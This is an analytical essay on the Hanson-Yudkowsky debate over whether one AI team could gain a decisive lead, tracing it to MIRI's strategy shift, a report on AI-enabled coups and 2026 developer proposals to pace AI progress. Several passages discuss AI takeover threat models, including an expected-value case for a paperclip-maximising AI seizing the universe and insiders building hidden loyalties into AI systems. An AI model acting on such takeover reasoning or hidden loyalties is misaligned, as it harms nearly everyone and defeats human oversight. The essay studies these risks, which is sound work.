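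Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, gave a reason one team might stay ahead. He used the example of brain emulations, computer copies of particular people's brains, which Hanson expected to arrive before hand-written AI. Let s be the amount of research a project has done, h its stock of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers it can run on each unit of hardware. Research accumulates at the rate h × e, and e rises as the research makes the software more efficient. If e rises in proportion to s, research doubles at regular intervals, and a project with ten times the hardware doubles its research ten times as often. A government could give a project that hardware, and a private firm might earn the money for it by selling music, books and games that its emulations had made.

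Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and customers would pay $100 an hour for its work. A firm that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up $100 an hour, which is what a rival would pay to hire the same engineer. Cheap emulations make the firm rich, but anyone else with money can invest in research too.

Shulman answered that selling the technology would give away the secret, and with it the firm's monopoly. This seems to me the crux, because Hanson's reasoning works if the leader rents its engineers to anyone, but if it keeps them to itself, rivals cannot hire them at any price and its lead can compound for as long as the secret lasts.

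### Bringing the work inside

Keeping secrets is not enough, however, as Yudkowsky himself explained. If a team produces 1% of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. The team's k, the further improvement that each improvement sets off, also shrinks in proportion to its share of the work, so a process that would have a k of 2 if the team did all the work has a k of 0.02 when it does 1%. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would notice a 0.5% gain, since companies and universities routinely put obstacles in their scientists' way that reduce their potential by more than 10%.

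To escape this limit, the team has to do more of the work itself. Engelbart's laboratory bought its chips and electricity from other companies, so its inventions couldn't directly improve the supply it used. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky contrasts this with advanced nanotechnology, where a factory that builds things atom by atom could make its own solar cells and the next factory.

He did not think the first country to own a self-copying machine would automatically win. He cites a calculation that such machines could spread across the Earth in two days, so even a week's lead might look decisive, but the owner would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing. Self-copying would also develop gradually. A factory might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need a chip from outside, and by the time one country could make every part, others would be close behind.

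Emulated researchers would remove the delay in design as well. Yudkowsky imagined a team that gets them working a day before anyone else, on hardware that runs them at 10,000 times human speed. In one hour they do more than a year's work. If they use it to reach 100,000 times human speed, they do another 11 years' work in the next hour. He said he didn't believe in this scenario, but used it to show that a given lead becomes more valuable as a team takes over its own supply chain and research.

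Hanson responded with extracts from *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay he had written in 1999. "Autarky" means self-sufficiency, and he thought futurists expected far too much of it because people still picture the ideal community as a small tribe that makes everything it needs. Futurists imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, though it would be easier to build them in Antarctica or under the sea and hardly anyone wants to. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. Automation doesn't require self-sufficiency either, since automated factories could specialise and send one another parts.

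Yudkowsky thought computing might be a counterexample, because a typical computer did its hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. He admitted that this proved nothing. The example is weaker now, because people who use an AI model mostly send their questions to a distant data centre full of specialised chips.

### The shape of the technology

In a comment on 29 November, Yudkowsky distinguished between technologies that are smooth, steep, or have cliffs. If a technology is smooth, nobody comes to dominate, even when every competitor keeps its work secret. If it is steep, the leader pulls away when competitors keep secrets but not when they share. If it has cliffs, competitors can share everything up to some date, and whoever makes the next discovery will still be able to take over the world. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and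 that AI had cliffs. Hanson said he had not yet seen the argument for the cliffs.

So far, AI progress has looked fast, but not so sudden that one team leaves the others behind. In September 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, explained how it was trained, and let anyone download it. Researchers also move between companies, and developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. Hanson had these kinds of leaks in mind, and they helped rivals catch up even though OpenAI did not want to share.

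A developer can still use its best model internally before releasing it. Until then, outsiders can't distill the model, and public comparisons understate the developer's lead. Now that AI does a good part of the work at a company like Anthropic, a few months of private use could be worth a lot. But a company that holds back its best product gives up revenue, and it needs revenue or investors to pay for computers.

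Those computers are also the main reason to doubt that a laboratory could cut itself off. Even Google, which designs some of its own AI chips, relies on other companies to manufacture them. Still, an AI developer is in a much better position than Engelbart was. If its own research produces half the progress it uses, a 50% gain in productivity speeds up the total by 25% rather than 0.5%.

Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes such loops using elasticities, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. If AI that is 1% better produces 0.5% more research, and 1% more research makes AI 0.6% better, then one trip round the loop turns a 1% gain into a further gain of 0.3%. Wu roughly estimates from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Wu also allows that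 AI might get better at AI research tests without getting better at other valuable work. A company with that kind of lead could pull ahead of other laboratories without being able to dominate other industries.

Hanson restated his position in 2023, in a post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes. He now expected the next growth transition "in the next few centuries" and thought it would take about a decade, after which the economy would double every few months or faster. In 2008 he had expected it within about a century and thought it would take a few years at most. As before, he expected smooth growth until then because a typical innovation is tiny compared with the world economy. He added that chatbots were especially unlike the AIs people feared, which would improve themselves, act across many fields and hide their intentions. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023,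 but it fits less well now that AI systems carry out research.

The best recent defence of the small team is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom* (2025). Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not lead to superintelligence. He expects a more brain-like method to do so, and thinks it could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little computing power and little further research. Competitors would then have no reason to copy the method until it was too late, and having more chips would not protect the big companies. The human brain is good evidence that such a method exists, since it runs on very little power and has mastered subjects that evolution never prepared it for. But it is much weaker evidence that a small team could find the method and get it working without the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought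 most tools need.

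## What the winning team or its AI would do with its power

If a team got too far ahead for anyone to catch, everyone else's future would depend on how it used its lead. The title of *Friendly Teams* refers to this worry. Hanson asks whether the rest of the world should have worried about how "friendly" Engelbart's team was, meaning whether the people on it would treat everyone else well if they came out on top. He was sure that people close to suddenly powerful teams had always judged this in "the usual human ways".

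### Two meanings of "friendly"

Hanson and Yudkowsky soon found that they were using "friendly" differently. In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe an AI's goals and behaviour, so an AI more powerful than everyone else could still be friendly, provided it didn't kill people or order them around. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence to say that one competitor's dominance was a reason to worry about its friendliness, which Yudkowsky accepted.

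Leaks, trade and antitrust law can help if the problem is domination, but they may not help if the problem is bad goals, because a hundred evenly matched AIs with bad goals could be as dangerous as one.

In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, Hanson distinguished the question of whether the winners of a race would treat the losers decently from the question of whether the winners' creations would cooperate with them or rebel. For the first problem, he suggested that rival projects merge, share information or buy shares in each other. He had in mind the board game Imperial, whose players are bankers lending to countries at war. A player whose country is under threat can fight the attacker or buy control of it.

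Yudkowsky said that rebellious creations were his main concern. Hanson thought this danger came from a few overconfident project leaders. He argued that if all leaders took the problem seriously, they would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow their growth enough to keep track of it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might modify itself a billion times, and its goals would have to survive every change. Even if each change had only a one in a billion chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survived all of them would be about 37%. He also thought that tests on a weak AI reveal little about a powerful one, which will face different conditions.

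Hanson asked why watching an AI grow through near-human levels would tell its makers nothing useful. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't show that watching the AI would be useless. A test that catches bad goals early is still worth having.

### Trade or takeover

Yudkowsky's case for building a friendly AI before any other kind starts from what the other kinds would do. In his example, an AI that cares only about making paperclips has a decisive lead, perhaps because it alone has advanced nanotechnology. He valued sharing and trading at 10 units to the AI and taking over the universe at 1,000, so he expected it to take over.

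If a failed takeover is worth nothing to the AI, an attempt has a higher expected value than a safe 10 units whenever its chance of success is above 10/1,000, or 1%. This threshold depends heavily on how much the AI values the whole universe. If it valued the universe at only 12 units, it would need a chance above 83% to justify giving up the safe 10. Yudkowsky's figures suit a goal like making paperclips, where more matter always lets the AI achieve more of its goal.

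Hanson replied that an AI that saw itself in a total war would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly". He also thought economists understood quite well how selfish beings cooperate. In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, he predicted that future minds would enforce some property rights, such as rights to land, to keep the peace among themselves. Humans who produced nothing could then live on a tiny share of an enormous income. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would coordinate well enough to cut humans out of their legal systems. Hanson's prediction also assumes many AIs that need rules to live with one another, so it does not apply to a single AI that needs nobody.

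In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky argued that having the option to rule the world doesn't determine what someone will do with it. A singleton could be a superintelligence, a world government with its own army, or a kind of operating system for the galaxy that changes only when 80% of the population votes for it. He found the idea of a future without a singleton abhorrent, because rival powers would waste most of their resources on defence and on racing to seize more, and nobody could stop a sadist who owned a computer full of captive minds.

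Yudkowsky proposed that a friendly singleton work out what people would want if they had thought their values through, look for what those wishes had in common across the whole species, and rewrite itself accordingly. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. He didn't want programmers to write in libertarianism, socialism or their own idea of happiness. He also hoped the proposal would let rival projects cooperate, because teams that all wanted to consult humanity wouldn't have to fight over whose AI came first, as they would if each wanted to impose its own politics.

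Hanson answered that the team would still have chosen a goal for everyone, even if that goal was very abstract, and that many people would see trying to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into fair shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it. This defends the plan's fairness well, but Hanson was asking about consent, which a fair plan can still lack. Teams could also disagree about how to extrapolate people's wishes, or what to do where those wishes conflict.

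### Is it war to write a program?

Hanson argued against the plan in *Total Tech Wars*. Every new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war. In a total war, each side believes the other will accept only complete victory, so it refuses to cooperate, tolerates little dissent and puts everything into winning. Hanson thought such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it, because the others then have to fight too. He did not want careless talk to start one, and noted that governments had already wasted a lot of money on technology races they thought they had to win.

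Yudkowsky disliked the phrase and preferred "winner take all", which he considered a property of the technology. If AI progress has cliffs, as he believed and Hanson doubted, talking about the danger does not create it.

In the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*, Hanson wrote that telling the world you are building an AI to take it over "sounds to me like a declaration of total war". Yudkowsky replied that someone fighting a total war "should at least stab someone in the throat" at some point, whereas he was writing a computer program and cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket. He also said he was happy to allow dissent and luxury.

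Hanson responded by comparing the project to a person about to step on an ant. The person may hardly be trying, but to the ant it could look like total war. If the person has badly underestimated how the ant can retaliate, the threat is a serious mistake. So if AIs can't easily take over the world, projects that announce such a plan could provoke a harmful conflict over a takeover that was never going to happen.

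Hanson's argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's here. Yudkowsky showed that his project was peaceful at the time, but outsiders would care about what happened once the program worked, and they would have to act before then. They would also have no way to check that the AI was as kind as its makers believed.

Secrecy would avoid the provocation, but outsiders would then have nothing to judge. Yudkowsky said his argument would hold even if the AI took two years to become powerful. Hanson replied that the world might notice the AI after one year and use the remaining year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

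In *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson nevertheless agreed that trying to be first with a friendly AI is the only reasonable strategy if Yudkowsky's premises hold and nobody can prevent every other attempt. As he summarised them, an AI can shoot past human level in under a week, nobody can contain it afterwards, and nobody knows its goals without careful proof. "I might well join your coalition, given these assumptions," he told Yudkowsky. But he didn't believe the assumptions, above all that an AI could improve so fast.

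### What the power would be for

In *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if someone handed him unlimited power. Doing nothing is also a choice, because it leaves the sick sick and the poor poor. Yudkowsky respected that choice in a person who feared destroying the world, but thought there were better options. He also argued that rulers with unlimited power lose their usual excuses for crushing enemies or spying on people in case they rebel, because nobody can threaten them.

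In his own picture of a good outcome, a superintelligence would set up a world that worked by better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when people no longer needed it. But this was only one person's opinion, and he considered himself barred from programming it into an AI.

Hanson imagined a dozen people standing around a ring of power on a pedestal. He said that if they couldn't make a deal and someone worse was about to grab the ring, he would take it himself. He accepted that the others might kill him before he reached it. Once he had it, he would think very carefully, ask for advice and make "no sudden moves". He approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans and objected only to people overestimating how likely they were to need the plans.

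Hanson's story also shows why the plan is dangerous even among people who mean well. Almost everyone around the pedestal can believe they would use the ring better than whoever else might take it, and if they all act on that belief, they will fight over it.

### MIRI's plan and its abandonment

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, tried to follow the plan for a time. In October 2013 he explained its strategy to three sceptical visitors, in a conversation whose transcript MIRI later published (MIRI, 2014). He said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of friendly AI, so "our mission: just go do it". MIRI would gather people who could identify the theoretical problems, and find the money to pay them.

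One visitor, Holden Karnofsky, asked whether MIRI should plan to build its own friendly AI or publish results for others to use. Yudkowsky had little hope that a random AI project 30 years later could take MIRI's results and make itself safe. He thought that whoever did the work would need to have designed for safety from the start, though the work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement".

Jacob Steinhardt, another visitor, thought that the more safety research was done, the later in the process developers could add safety. The third visitor, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because some of its parts, such as a vision system, had learned from data in ways nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about a vision system but much more pessimistic about building a large, powerful AI first and trying to make it friendly afterwards.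 AI companies now do roughly this when they train a huge network on text and then adjust its behaviour.

MIRI's research did not produce a design for a friendly AI. In 2020 the institute reported limited progress on the work it had been most excited about, and in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky had already called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs.

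His 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes the same case at length. They argue that nobody using anything like present methods can give a superintelligence the goals its builders intend, so it makes no difference who builds it first. They want an international treaty to stop the work, and governments ready to enforce it by destroying data centres if necessary.

Yudkowsky thus came to recommend something close to the reaction Hanson had warned him about. In 2008 he did not see why the world should treat a well-meaning AI project as an attack. By 2023 he wanted states to treat any project of that kind as a threat to everyone's life, whatever its builders intended. His new plan also depends on governments being able to stop every serious attempt, while his old plan was based on the premise that they could not.

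### When the AI obeys a few people

Yudkowsky worried mainly about AIs that nobody controls. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers how a few people could use AIs they control to seize power. Coups have always depended on soldiers and officials. If AI systems do the work of these people, a leader no longer needs their consent.

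The report describes several ways people could use AI to seize a country. A head of state could replace staff with AIs loyal to the leader personally. Insiders at an AI developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and government later adopt. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, look for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the strongest systems. Nobody has yet seized a country this way, so the report's argument is based on reasoning about what AI could do.

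An AI that carried out a coup for its owners would pass Hanson's test for a product, because it would be cooperating with its creators, but fail Yudkowsky's, because its behaviour would be bad for nearly everyone else. Hanson's original question about the team, which Yudkowsky had set aside, therefore matters again. Better methods for making AIs obey would make a badly intentioned team more dangerous.

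### The developers' proposals to slow down

By late 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were arguing that AI was advancing too fast. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve AI.

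The evaluators are the most direct answer to Hanson's question about how outsiders should judge a leading team, because they could see what it was doing before it won. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with some. He denies that his company is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which was more or less the plan in 2008, and says he wants to make responsible practices attractive enough for rivals to copy. Yet his position keeps much of the old racing logic. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he admits that his approach works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

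Anthropic has also set itself a small speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter post that cites Reuters (Parekh, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment.

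If a new generation of models takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens each round by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by about half. A 14-day wait would double a two-week round, so a fixed wait does more to restrain a very fast foom than to slow present progress. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, so the waits would total only 84 days.

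OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power, which is close to Hanson's view. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes a passage warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a dominant AI could be harmless if it had the right goals, but Altman and Brockman think the size of its lead over people matters too.

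The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Downes's commentary on the post, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but limits that the companies can agree among themselves to raise give outsiders little protection unless someone else judges the safeguards.

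In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.
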